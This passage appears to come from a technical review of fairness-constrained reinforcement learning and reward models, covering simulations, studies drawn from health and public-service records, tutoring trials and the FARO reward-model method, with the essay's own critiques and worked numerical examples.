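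This reward has no penalty for accepting unqualified people, so accepting everyone maximises the reward at any single step and also satisfies demographic parity. But in one of the simulated populations, higher acceptance rates lower qualification rates, as could happen if people had less reason to prepare. If accepting everyone eventually reduced the qualified share to 30%, the reward would settle at 0.30. A stricter policy that accepts 80% of qualified people and keeps the qualified share at 90% would earn 0.72, but a short-sighted algorithm won't adopt it because the first step towards it lowers the immediate reward.

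Yin and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning methods with short-sighted policies, some with a penalty for violating demographic parity. In the population just described, reinforcement learning gave up some early reward and brought both groups to high qualification rates. In the second population, whose features were fitted to American census data, a short-sighted policy with the fairness penalty drove the groups' qualification rates apart and violated demographic parity more over time. The reinforcement learning policies raised both groups' qualification rates and had lower average losses over 150 steps.

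Both results support the idea that a constraint should cover the whole sequence of decisions. However, the first population was built so that short-term and long-term rewards conflict, which favours a method that looks ahead. In another test, on the census-based population, reinforcement learning with a fairness penalty that grew over time reduced the accumulated disparity faster than reinforcement learning without one, but it also increased the accumulated loss.

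A policy that turns away qualified people now so that more people will qualify later may be hard to defend to those it turns away. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody can truly validate such methods without deploying them on actual populations, which may be "practically and ethically fraught".

### How much depends on the assumed response

The simulations make different assumptions about how being accepted or refused affects people. In the lending simulation, an approval can raise or lower a person's score. In one of the populations simulated by Yin and colleagues, easy acceptance makes people less qualified. In *Equal Improvability* (2022), people who are refused make an effort to improve, and those just below the acceptance threshold improve the most.

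*Equal Improvability* proposes a criterion under which rejected people in every group should have the same chance of being accepted after a limited effort. One of its tests changes the formula for effort so that rejected people improve less. With the values used, anyone more than 0.8 points below the threshold does not improve at all. Under this formula, three other fairness criteria made the groups' score distributions less alike over time, while Equal Improvability made them more alike. This single example was chosen to show that such a case exists, but it illustrates how much the results can depend on a simulator's effort formula.

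*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) reaches a more general result. It analyses where groups' qualification rates eventually settle under demographic parity and equal opportunity, and finds that the same constraint can have opposite effects depending on how people respond. The harm warned of in 2018 is therefore still possible, but nobody can tell whether a particular constraint will cause it without knowing how people will respond.

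For the salt-reduction app, the equivalent question is how reminders affect later behaviour. Sending more reminders to a group that chooses low-salt food less often could close the gap if reminders build a habit, or widen it if people tire of them. Whoever builds the simulator has to choose between these assumptions or estimate the effect from real participants.

Random variation can also bring a gap back. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups with equal advantages and finds that they are equal on average in the long run, though chance repeatedly pushes them apart for a while. If one group has even a very small built-in advantage from network effects, the separation can become permanent. An operator who measures equal outcomes once therefore cannot assume they will last.

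*FairSense* deals with this uncertainty by simulating many combinations of assumptions and estimating which ones affect long-term fairness most. In its lending example, the outcome depends on the choice of policy and other parameters, such as how the bank values profits and losses. The paper describes its simulations as "what-if" analysis, whose validity depends on how accurately the model represents the real environment. Testing many assumptions can show which ones are worth measuring in practice, but it can't determine which are true.

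### Several tasks, one constraint

A personalised assistant usually has more than one task, and a fairness constraint on one task may not protect users in another. Song and colleagues tested this with RiverSwim, a standard toy problem in which a swimmer tries to move upstream through seven positions. The same actions move two groups of swimmers differently. The first task rewards reaching the last position, and the second rewards swimming past the third.

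The two tasks are closely related, since both require swimming in the same direction. Even so, when Song and colleagues trained a policy with a limit on the gap in only the first task, the policy exceeded that limit by a wide margin in the second. Their own method, which limits the gap in both tasks, had no significant violations in either and still achieved a high return on the first.

They also ran six comparisons with simulated robots, in which each "social group" was a type of robot body. In one, the groups were a standard running robot and a version with feet twice as large, and the two tasks were running forwards and backwards. The comparison method limited the gap on one task at a time, switching between them during training. Limiting both gaps together reduced the larger of the two by 17% to 58%. In the comparison with the large-footed robot, it fell from 392 to 166 points of return.

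Song and colleagues report that average returns did not fall significantly. Both methods in the robot tests have a constraint, so we can't tell from the results how much disparity there would have been without one. The experiments test whether the algorithm can control two gaps at once. Robots that differ in foot size are suitable for that test, but they provide little evidence about fairness between people.

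### A smaller gap with half the reward

Some of the clearest evidence of levelling down comes from tests of fair-PPO, a fixed-penalty method. La Malfa and colleagues ran the tests in a game where simulated players plant, ripen and eat berries. One team prefers red berries and the other blue. Half the players on each team can move only every second turn, and the fairness criterion compares these slow players with the fast ones.

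The best penalty weights reduced the difference in reward between fast and slow players by 50–60% compared with ordinary PPO, but both groups collected only about half as much reward. In the setting with the smallest difference, fast players' reward fell by 56% and slow players' by 53%.

Much of the apparent improvement may reflect these losses. In another setting, both groups lost 47% of their reward. If fast players earned 100 points and slow players 80, a 47% loss would leave them with 53 and 42.4. The gap would also shrink by 47%, from 20 points to 10.6, but slow players would still earn 80% as much as fast ones. Even in the setting with the smallest gap, the ratio of slow players' reward to fast players' rose by only about 7%.

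La Malfa and colleagues interpret the results as comparable sacrifices by both groups. The penalty should protect the slow players, so making them worse off is a failure unless equality between the groups matters more than what the slow players receive.

A different criterion, which compared a game of all fast players with the same game of all slow players, gave better results for some weights. One setting raised rewards by 5% in the fast game and 18% in the slow one, and left a disparity of 0.41. The setting with the smallest disparity, 0.25, reduced rewards by 38% in the fast game and 42% in the slow one, which made it the worst of the four reported settings for slow players.

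The players in this game act for themselves and compete for berries, whereas an assistant acts for its users. The size of the loss in the game therefore doesn't apply to assistants.

### A thermostat for three simulated people

The simulation closest to a household assistant is in *FaiR-IoT* (Elmalaki, 2021), where three layers of learning algorithms control the heating of a house whose occupants prefer different temperatures.

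The first layer learns a separate policy for each person. Its state is the indoor temperature and the person's current activity, such as sleeping, washing dishes or running on a treadmill. Its action is a thermostat setting between 70°F and 80°F. The reward depends on a standard index of thermal comfort, which runs from −3 (very cold) to 3 (very hot) and accounts for activity, clothing and air conditions.

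The second layer, the governor, learns for each person how often the first layer should change the setting and how long to wait before judging the result. People differ in how quickly they feel a change in temperature, so one schedule would not suit everyone.

The third layer, the mediator, combines the settings chosen for each person into one. It gives each person a weight of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the weights add up to 1. For example, if those settings are 72°F, 76°F and 78°F and the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the thermostat is set to 0.2 × 72 + 0.4 × 76 + 0.4 × 78 = 76°F. The mediator then observes everyone's comfort and learns which weights work best.

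Elmalaki first trained the mediator without a fairness term, and it learned to give all the weight to the third occupant. She attributes this to that person spending the most time at home, so satisfying them raised total comfort the most. Maximising an average can similarly favour the largest group, though here the advantage came from time spent at home.

She then changed the mediator's reward to

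(1 − ζ) · (change in comfort) + ζ · (change in fairness),

with ζ = 0.5. To measure fairness, the program calculates each person's average weight over time, counting recent weights more heavily. It then takes the coefficient of variation of these averages, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A lower value means that the three people have had more equal influence. Like fair-PPO's, this is a fixed penalty.

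With the fairness term, the mediator switched between six combinations of weights and favoured different people at different times, but total comfort no longer reached its maximum. The coefficient of variation improved by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32. When one of three people has all the weight, the coefficient is 1.73. Dividing that by 32 gives 0.055, which would correspond to average weights of about 31.5%, 33.3% and 35.2%.

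That improvement is in influence over the thermostat, not comfort. Suppose two people prefer 70°F and one prefers 78°F. Equal weights give a setting of about 73°F, which is 3 degrees too warm for two of them and 5 degrees too cold for the third. The formula also counts weight given to people while they are out, so an occupant could have a fair share of influence by this measure but have most of it while away.

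In a separate experiment that did measure comfort, the adaptive system improved the comfort score by 42% over a fixed setting of 70°F and by 59% over one of 76°F. This comparison measures the benefit of adapting to people, not of the fairness term.

All the people were simulated, and Elmalaki cites safety and COVID-19 restrictions as reasons for not using real participants. Elmalaki modelled each occupant as a source of body heat with a daily schedule over five working days, and assumed that age and sex made no difference. The study measured fairness between three individuals sharing a house, not between demographic groups.

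The method would suit an assistant that chooses one setting for several people, such as the music or lighting in a shared room. A chatbot can give each user a different reply, so it doesn't need to divide influence over a single setting. It faces a similar compromise only when it can't tell its users' preferences apart.

### Experiments with participants

Unlike simulated users, real participants can report whether an allocation seems fair to them. In an online Tetris study by Claure and colleagues (2019), a computer used players' scores to choose who took each turn. Chen and colleagues report that players trusted the system significantly more when it guaranteed each of them a minimum share of the turns.

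Chen and colleagues followed this with an online quiz in which an algorithm decided which of two people would answer each question. They recruited 40 pairs, each with one person from the United States and one from India, and 37 pairs finished. The questions asked players to identify states and famous people from the two countries. Each pair took two quizzes of 44 questions, one run by an algorithm that considered the topic and one by an algorithm that ignored it. Both algorithms guaranteed each player about a third of the questions.

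The pairs answered 56% of questions correctly with the topic-aware algorithm and 49% with the other, a statistically significant difference. The improvement was greatest when each player was much better at one of the topics. In 27 of the pairs, both players also rated fairness and trust on a seven-point scale. The topic-aware algorithm's ratings were no more than half a point below the other's, which was the margin the researchers had set.

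Both algorithms in this experiment had the fairness constraint, so the experiment does not measure the constraint's effect. Chen and colleagues left out a version without it because their simulations suggested that the constraint matters mainly when one person is better at everything, which they expected to be rare in this quiz. In a simulation of that case, they estimated that raising the guaranteed share from zero to 45% would lower the success rate from about 37% to 32%.

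Neither game tests whether a constraint helps a group that an assistant serves badly. The Tetris study compares play with and without a guarantee, but it measures trust rather than benefit. A person may trust an app that sends everyone the same number of reminders even if those reminders don't change what they eat. In the quiz, it isn't clear that getting more questions benefits a player. To test the salt app's constraint, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to a constrained or an unconstrained policy and compare how much salt each group eats.

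## Recorded data from health and public services

Health programmes and public agencies keep records of what they offered people and what happened next. Researchers can use these records to estimate how a fairness-constrained policy would have performed, without deploying it. Most of the evidence in this area consists of such estimates. A few trials ran a learned policy on patients or students, but none of those policies had a fairness constraint.

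### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from decisions that an older policy made. The simplest method gives each recorded decision a weight:

weight = (chance that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (chance that the old policy took it).

The evaluator multiplies each recorded reward by its weight and averages the results over all records. Actions that the new policy would take more often therefore count more.

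Suppose a care programme chose at random to phone 90% of its patients and visit the other 10%. In 1,000 records, 450 of the 900 calls and 70 of the 100 visits had a good result. A new policy would visit half of the patients. Each call then has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each visit has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimated success rate is

(0.5/0.9 × 450 + 0.5/0.1 × 70) / 1,000 = (250 + 350) / 1,000 = 60%.

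More than half of this estimate comes from 100 visits. In a minority group with 100 records and the same success rates, that share would come from 10 visits. One more or one fewer success among those 10 would move the group's estimate by 5 percentage points. The standard error would be about 12 points for this group, compared with 4 points for the 1,000 records. A live test of the new policy on 100 people would have a standard error of about 5 points.

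The problem is worse for actions that were rarely tried. If the old programme had visited only 1% of patients, each visit would have a weight of 50. A group of 100 would have about one visit on record, and whether it succeeded would change the group's estimate by 50 percentage points. If the programme had never made visits, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Evaluators therefore assume overlap, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every relevant action in every kind of case.

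Over a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a 12-week record has a weight of 2¹², or 4,096, and a single patient can dominate the estimate. Studies of sequences therefore often use fitted Q evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total future reward from each state and action under the new policy. For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate used in the prescription study takes the predicted reward under the new policy and adds

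weight × (recorded reward − predicted reward for the recorded action).

Predictions make the estimate less erratic, but a model fitted mostly to the majority can make predictions for a minority that are consistently too high or too low. Both approaches also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the result. If staff tended to visit frail patients but did not record frailty, visits would look less effective than they are.

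### A separate safety threshold for each group

*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a care programme for people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Each week, staff decide whom to contact and how, for example by phone, with a home visit or through a clinician. The reward is negative when a patient has an adverse event, such as an acute health crisis, and zero otherwise.

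The FG-FARL method first fits a model that predicts the risk of an adverse event from a patient's current state. It then sets a risk threshold for each group and treats states below the threshold as safe. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the staff's recorded actions in the safe states.

The thresholds can follow one of two rules. In coverage mode, each group's threshold is the 90th percentile of its own risk scores, so about 90% of every group's states count as safe. In harm mode, each group gets the highest threshold that keeps the rate of adverse events in its safe states below a common cap. A group with fewer than 200 records for setting the threshold gets the general threshold instead, so the smallest groups may not get a threshold of their own.

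"Coverage" here means the share of a group's states that the method treats as safe, not the share of patients who receive a call or a visit. Equal coverage therefore does not guarantee equal access to care.

In coverage mode with racial groups, coverage ranged from 87.5% to 88.1%, and the rate of adverse events in safe states ranged from 1.1% to 1.2%. In harm mode, coverage rose to at least 99.6% in every group, and the rate of adverse events rose to between 1.6% and 1.8%. The cap was two percentage points above the rate under a common threshold, which would put it at about 3%, so it seems to have been too loose to restrict anything. Basu and colleagues conclude that FG-FARL improves fairness, but the improvement can't be measured from their tables, which don't give the spread between groups under a common threshold.

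The doubly robust estimate of FG-FARL's value was −0.157 (95% interval −0.171 to −0.144). A simpler policy, which imitates the staff but reweights the groups, had the same estimate (interval −0.170 to −0.143).

| Group | Patient records | Estimated value | 95% interval | p-value, FG-FARL against reweighted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 | 0.988 |
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 | 0.972 |
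| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 | 0.950 |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 | 0.994 |
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 | 0.972 |

The p-values compare the two methods within each group, so high values do not mean that the groups fared equally. The interval for "Other" overlaps neither the White nor the Black interval, although Basu and colleagues write that the estimates overlap across groups. A gap of about 0.08 between "Other" and White patients remains under both methods. It may reflect differences in health rather than in care, and equal coverage was not designed to close it. The Hispanic interval is about three times as wide as the White one because the Hispanic group is smaller.

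The similar values do not rule out that fairness worsens outcomes, because both policies imitate the same staff, adverse events are rare, and the learned policy hardly personalises. Its largest listed coefficient is 0.004, so patients of different ages get almost the same mix of recommended actions. Basu and colleagues also tried a neural method, whose estimated values ranged from −4.3 to 4.2. Positive values should be impossible, since the reward as they describe it is never above zero. They treat these figures as a sensitivity check because the method is unstable.

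All seven authors are affiliated with Waymark, the company that supplied the data. The results are estimates from records, and no patient received care under FG-FARL.

### Counselling calls for patients at risk from opioids

The PowerED programme, described earlier, did run a learning algorithm on patients in one arm of a randomised trial, while patients in the other arm received weekly calls from a counsellor. Wang and colleagues note that the algorithm had no fairness constraint, although its designers left sensitive attributes out of its inputs. The counterfactually fair policies came later, and researchers have estimated their results only from the records of 207 patients.

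Wang and colleagues measured unfairness as the share of weekly decisions that would change if the patient belonged to another group. They estimated 61% for sex and 39% for ethnicity under a policy that could use those attributes. That policy tended to give more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. A counterfactually fair policy reduced the shares to 7% and 16%, but leaving the attribute out achieved most of that reduction, lowering them to 8% and 21%.

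Zhang and colleagues analysed the same patients with their rank-matching method. For ethnicity, it reduced the share to 10%, compared with 17% when the attribute was left out and 18% with Wang and colleagues' method. For sex, leaving the attribute out gave the lowest share, at 6%, compared with 9% for rank matching. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the pain scores the policy uses, in which case the correction mainly adds estimation error.

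Zhang and colleagues calculated the unfairness measure with the same procedure their method uses to estimate what patients would have reported if they had belonged to another group. This may favour their method, and they acknowledge that the measure is only as accurate as those estimates.

In both papers, fairness had little effect on the estimated reward, which reflects patients' reported opioid risk, but so did almost everything else. In the ethnicity analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the fair policy and the policy that could use ethnicity both scored 57.26, while choosing calls at random scored 56.92. Because even random choice lowered the reward by only 0.6%, the data provide little evidence about how much fairness reduces it. These results also don't establish whether fairer access to counsellors would reduce opioid misuse in any group.

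### Equal offers, equal take-up and equal outcomes

A health app or a public agency can usually offer help but can't make people accept it. Zhou (2024), in *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, therefore separates the offer, the take-up and the outcome. If an offer affects people only by changing whether they take up the help, then for people with the same characteristics

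benefit of an offer = increase in take-up × benefit of take-up.

Suppose a reminder raises attendance at a benefits interview by 20 percentage points in group A and 10 in group B, perhaps because more people in group B lack childcare. Attending is worth $500 to a member of group A and $800 to a member of group B. A reminder is then worth an average of $100 in group A and $80 in group B. If the agency reminds 40% of group A, the share of group B that it should remind depends on what it wants to equalise:

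| Aim | Share of group B reminded |
|---|---|
| Equal offers | 40% |
| Equal increase in attendance | 80% |
| Equal average gain in benefits | 50% |

The last two rows equalise improvements, not final levels.

**Benefit-renewal reminders.** People who receive food assistance through SNAP, a US federal programme, must complete an interview every year to keep it. Zhou analysed text-message reminders for these interviews in San Francisco, using the total benefit received over the next 12 months as the outcome. The people most likely to respond to a reminder also tended to gain most from attending, but this rank correlation was weaker for nonwhite recipients (0.45) than for white recipients (0.68). Zhou attributes the estimated racial gap in the effect of targeted reminders almost entirely to the reminders' smaller effect on attendance among nonwhite recipients.

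Zhou also calculated what share of nonwhite recipients the agency would have to remind for their average gain to match that of the white recipients it reminded. When the agency reminded the most promising 50% of white recipients, their average gain was $12.22, and matching it meant reminding 72% of nonwhite recipients. Zhou presents this as the extra outreach needed for equality. But the average gain falls as an agency works down its ranking (among white recipients, it was $39.37 for the top 10%), so matching it at a larger share implies that nonwhite recipients gained more per reminder. By the same figures, reminding half of each group would bring an average gain of about $22 to the nonwhite recipients reminded and $12 to the white ones. This fits poorly with Zhou's conclusion that efficient targeting would favour white recipients, so the gap in attendance is better supported than the gap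 in money.

Another weakness of the data is that recipients chose whether to sign up for reminders, so the estimates rely on recorded characteristics to account for that choice. The estimates were also unstable on the test data, which Zhou pooled with the training data to compare the policies' outcomes. Zhou suggests better outreach might reduce racial gaps more effectively than a constraint on who gets reminders. For example, a reminder in the recipient's own language could raise attendance in the group that responds less, whereas a constraint can only redistribute the existing reminders.

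In Oregon, a lottery gave some low-income adults the chance to enrol in Medicaid. Zhou treats winning as the offer, having insurance as take-up and the number of doctor visits as the outcome. White people were more likely to take up insurance than others with the same expected benefit. Under the estimated best policy without a fairness constraint, take-up differed by about 6 percentage points by race and 4 by gender. A constraint could reduce these gaps with a loss equivalent to about a hundredth of a doctor visit per person or less, although Zhou chose the relative values of visits and enrolment arbitrarily.

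When the constraint was a light penalty on the racial gap, it mainly raised enrolment in the group with the lower rate. Heavier penalties produced smaller gains for that group and mainly reduced white enrolment, which is closer to levelling down.

In Cook County, Illinois, an algorithm recommends whether to supervise defendants released before trial, and a judge decides. Supervision is a burden because it can include electronic monitoring. Zhou estimated that a fairness constraint could substantially reduce supervision of nonwhite defendants while slightly increasing it for white defendants and slightly raising the overall cost of supervision and missed court dates. Zhou found much less room to reduce the gap between women and men.

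These estimates are weaker than those from the Oregon lottery. The algorithm always makes the same recommendation for the same recorded characteristics, so the data contain no matching cases in which supervision was recommended for one person and not for another. Zhou had to extrapolate how judges would respond to the opposite recommendation. Zhou calls the analysis exploratory and concedes that the records probably omit factors that influenced both the judges' decisions and the outcomes.

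### What happened when learned policies ran

The clearest results by group come from tutoring. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. For half of them, a learning algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem by estimating the student's knowledge from their attempts, code and chatbot conversations, then simulating possible sequences of problems. The other students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

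Among the 770 students analysed, personalisation raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations on a final exam taken without AI.

| Students | Gain in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| With prior Python skill | 0.008 | 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | 0.752 |

Personalisation appears to have narrowed the gap between beginners and experienced students by about 0.2 standard deviations, with no sign that experienced students did worse. Chung and colleagues explain that a fixed sequence suits the middle of the class, so the students it suits badly have the most to gain from an adaptive one. The algorithm could also choose problems for each student separately, and giving one student an easier problem did not limit what another could receive, whereas PowerED had to share out counsellors' limited time.

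The narrowing is less certain than the beginners' gain. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference between beginners and experienced students, so a difference of 0.21 could be due to chance. The evidence of a difference between the two types of school is weaker still. Chung and colleagues report that testing the differences directly gave results consistent with the separate estimates. The analysis excludes students who dropped out, though dropout did not differ significantly between the two arms. The groups are defined by skill and school, so the results do not show how personalisation affected gaps by sex or ethnicity.

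The tutor had no fairness constraint, but every student in both arms had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module, which typically required 15 problems. Chung and colleagues added this rule to make the arms comparable. It also prevented the algorithm from giving beginners only easy work, much as the content limits of Celis and colleagues guarantee every user a minimum share of each category.

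An earlier maths tutor gave a similar result. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) reports two separate studies in which students who scored 0 to 2 out of 8 on a first test gained more than 2 points on average with the learned policy. Other students did no worse with it than without it. Very low scorers tend to improve on a second test anyway, so the advantage over the control group matters more than the gain, and the paper describes that advantage only as a trend.

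Health-app trials provide less evidence about group disparities. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* reports a 30-day study that enrolled 93 people, 54 of whom took an active part. This sample is too small to detect anything but very large gaps between demographic groups.

None of these studies is a randomised trial of a fairness-constrained health or tutoring assistant. Researchers could run one by adapting the design of LowSalt4Life 2, the salt-app trial. As Gonzalez and colleagues describe, after two months the trial re-randomises participants who receive reminders, either to keep the original reminder rule or to switch to the learned policy. A fairness-constrained policy could be a third option at that point.

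## Experiments on the reward models of language-model assistants

A reward model that predicts some users' preferences poorly can make the chatbot trained on it worse for them. Researchers have looked for such errors, trained reward models under fairness constraints, and tried other ways of protecting small groups. Most of these experiments test only the reward model, without training a chatbot on its scores.

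### Equal average scores for different groups

Many bias tests for language models change one detail of a prompt, for example "he" to "she", and check whether the output changes. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, object that users rarely state their group and that different groups ask different questions. Changing a pronoun can't show whether a chatbot answers economists' and physicists' questions equally well.

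They propose a criterion that lets the prompts differ. Take prompts and replies from each group, all of equal quality, and score them with the reward model r. The model is fair if

| mean r for group A − mean r for group B | ≤ ε for every pair of groups A and B.

They call this demographic parity, but it compares rewards instead of actions, so it is closer to return parity.

The test needs equally good replies from different groups. Song and colleagues used the abstracts of 2,000 scientific papers from each of eight disciplines, including physics, economics and quantitative biology, and treated each discipline as an occupational group. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the reply was the paper's own abstract. Eight reward models then scored the replies.

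Every model gave the disciplines significantly different average scores, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed in each model. With 16,000 texts, however, even small differences are statistically significant. The F statistics in the paper imply that discipline accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores in the least affected model and 18% in the most affected.

Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, had the smallest gaps relative to their average scores, at 12% and 10%. The other six had gaps of 40% to 263%. But this measure depends on where a model's zero point lies. If two groups average 1 and 2 points, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 points to every score reduces it to 9% without changing which reply the model ranks higher. The share of variation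 due to discipline doesn't have this problem, and the top-ranked model was the second worst of the eight on that measure, at 16%.

The fact that groups ask different questions also counts against the benchmark itself. A chatbot that maximises reward with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting model π₀ ends up with

π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

As with the dialect scores described earlier, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't affect what the chatbot learns. A reward model could therefore score every reply to economists' questions two points lower and still produce the same chatbot for them. It could also give economists and physicists equal average scores while ranking the replies to economists in the wrong order. The benchmark has only one reply per prompt, so it can't detect a wrong order.

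*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, a master's thesis (Song, 2025), reports an experiment with the small language model Phi-1.5 in which bias in a reward model carried over into the model trained on it. By the formula above, a bonus for a whole topic can't have this effect if training reaches the optimum, so the bias would have to come from how the reward model compared competing replies, or from training that stopped short of the optimum.

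A more direct test is whether a reward model prefers the same replies to a prompt as members of each group do. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (2025) measured this agreement on real-world data for nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, and found significant differences between groups.

### FARO: a constraint on how well the model predicts each group

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* introduces a method, FARO, that constrains this kind of agreement during training. Each training example consists of a prompt, the reply a rater chose, the reply they rejected, and the rater's group. Let p be the probability that the reward model, by the Bradley-Terry formula, gives to the rater's actual choice. If p is above 0.5, the model has ranked the pair correctly. Ranking thus becomes a yes-or-no classification task, and FARO can borrow three constraints from research on fair classification:

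- Under demographic parity, the average of p must be the same in every group, up to a tolerance.
- Under equalised odds, the average must be the same across groups among the pairs that the model ranks correctly, and also among the pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- Under counterfactual fairness, the average must be the same across groups among people who share some other attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

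These definitions differ from the usual ones. Demographic parity normally ignores whether predictions are correct, but here it requires the model to predict every group's choices equally well. Equalised odds normally sorts people by their true need or outcome, whereas FARO's version sorts pairs by whether the model ranked them correctly. If p averages 0.8 on correctly ranked pairs and 0.3 on the others in both groups, FARO's version holds even when the model ranks 90% of group A's pairs correctly and only 60% of group B's. FARO's version of counterfactual fairness involves no hypothetical change of group and needs no causal model.

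FARO constrains the average of p because the share of correctly ranked pairs is hard to train on. That share changes only when a pair crosses 0.5, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged and provides no gradient for training, whereas the average of p changes smoothly. The paper states that the gap between groups in average p is never smaller than the true gap, but this is wrong if the true gap is the difference in the share of correctly ranked pairs. For example, if p is 0.6 on all of group A's pairs, and 0.9 on 60% of group B's pairs and 0.15 on the rest, both groups average 0.6, but the model ranks all of group A's pairs correctly and only 60% of group B's.

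The parity constraint can also cause levelling down. Suppose group A's raters split evenly between two replies, while 80% of group B's raters choose the first. Whatever the model predicts for group A, it gives their actual choices an average probability of 50%. If the constraint allows no gap between the groups, the average for group B must fall to 50% too, so the model's predictions can't reflect the preference that most of group B shares.

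Comparing each group with one reference group keeps the number of constraints manageable. Three genders and three kinds of employment make nine combined groups, which form 36 pairs but need only eight comparisons with a reference group. However, two other groups can then differ from each other by as much as the sum of their tolerances.

FARO uses the Lagrangian method to enforce the constraints. In each round it trains a reward model from new random starting values and then adjusts the multipliers. The paper proves a limit on how much the final model can violate the constraints if its parameters are averaged over all rounds. But the proof assumes that the problem is convex, meaning roughly that averaging two solutions can't make things worse, and this isn't true of neural networks. The limit also includes an error term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons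 in the smallest group, so the term is ten times larger when that group has 100 comparisons than when it has 10,000.

### What changed under FARO

The first test used American census data on employment rather than language data. The parity constraint reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%, which was within the margin of error. The reduction under equalised odds, from 11.2 to 7.3 points, was also small compared with the variation between runs.

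The researchers built reward models from three small language models and trained them on PRISM, a collection of people's choices between chatbot replies that includes demographic details about the raters. They tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning that the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". A positive bias score means that the wrong answers tend to follow stereotypes, and zero means that they lean neither toward nor against stereotypes.

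The table gives the bias score on ambiguous questions, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Original | Parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 (63.9%) | 6.81 (63.2%) | 12.96 (63.7%) | 10.55 (62.9%) |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 (42.1%) | 9.15 (46.6%) | 10.86 (44.0%) | 9.01 (45.9%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 (59.0%) | 9.11 (59.2%) | 10.87 (57.7%) | 8.04 (58.9%) |

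The best result was for Gemma under the parity constraint, which cut bias by more than half and hardly changed accuracy. With the other two models, parity reduced bias by 20% to 23%. Equalised odds reduced it by 5% to 12%. On questions where the text does contain the answer, all three original models had little bias, and every version of FARO moved the bias of Gemma and Qwen slightly further from zero.

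The comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data or from using a reward model to pick the answer. The constraint probably did matter for Gemma, since all three versions used the same data and their results differed widely.

In the second test, each language model wrote ten replies to each prompt mentioning people with particular characteristics, such as a disability. The FARO reward model picked one reply, and a separate program scored its toxicity. With Gemma, toxicity fell to 19% of its level without re-ranking when the reward model used equalised odds, 36% with counterfactual fairness and 46% with parity. The paper gives 71% for the baseline. With Phi and Qwen, toxicity stayed between 91% and 99.5% of its original level. Equalised odds had the weakest effect on BBQ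 in all three models but the strongest on toxicity in two of them, so the results don't establish which constraint is best.

Neither test measures how well an assistant serves its users. BBQ measures stereotypes about the people mentioned in a question, whereas the constraint concerned the raters' own groups. A chatbot could answer questions about disabled people without prejudice and still give disabled users poor advice. The paper reports that each version reduced the violation of its own constraint by between 0.05 and 0.55, but it does not give the size of the violation before or after. In both tests, the reward model only chose among given answers or finished replies, and the researchers did not use it to train a chatbot.

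### Whether a fair reward model produces a fair chatbot

The paper tries to bridge this gap with a theorem about two chatbots that start from the same language model and use the same β, one trained with a FARO reward model and the other with an ordinary one. According to the theorem, the disparity of the first is at most that of the second plus a small error.

The proof in the appendix starts from the formula for the optimal chatbot given above, in which a larger difference between two replies' scores leads to a larger difference between their probabilities. Its conclusion, that a reward model with a smaller disparity always produces a chatbot with a smaller disparity, doesn't follow, because the chatbot's disparity also depends on the starting model.

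A small example shows how the step can fail. Suppose each group asks one question with a good and a bad reply, and β is 1. The starting model gives the good reply to group A 80% of the time and to group B 50% of the time. An ordinary reward model might score group A's two replies equally and score group B's good reply 1.39 points higher than the bad one, which multiplies the good reply's odds by four. A fair reward model might score the good reply 0.69 points higher in both groups, which doubles its odds.

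| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model: good replies | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Ordinary reward model: probability for the good reply | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Chatbot trained on it: good replies | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Fair reward model: probability for the good reply | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| Chatbot trained on it: good replies | 89% | 67% | 22 points |

In this case, the ordinary reward model happens to correct the starting model's disparity, while the fair one leaves most of it in place. The appendix doesn't prove that a fairer reward model always helps, and the experiments don't test whether it does. Cases like this may be rare, and a fairer reward model may usually help.

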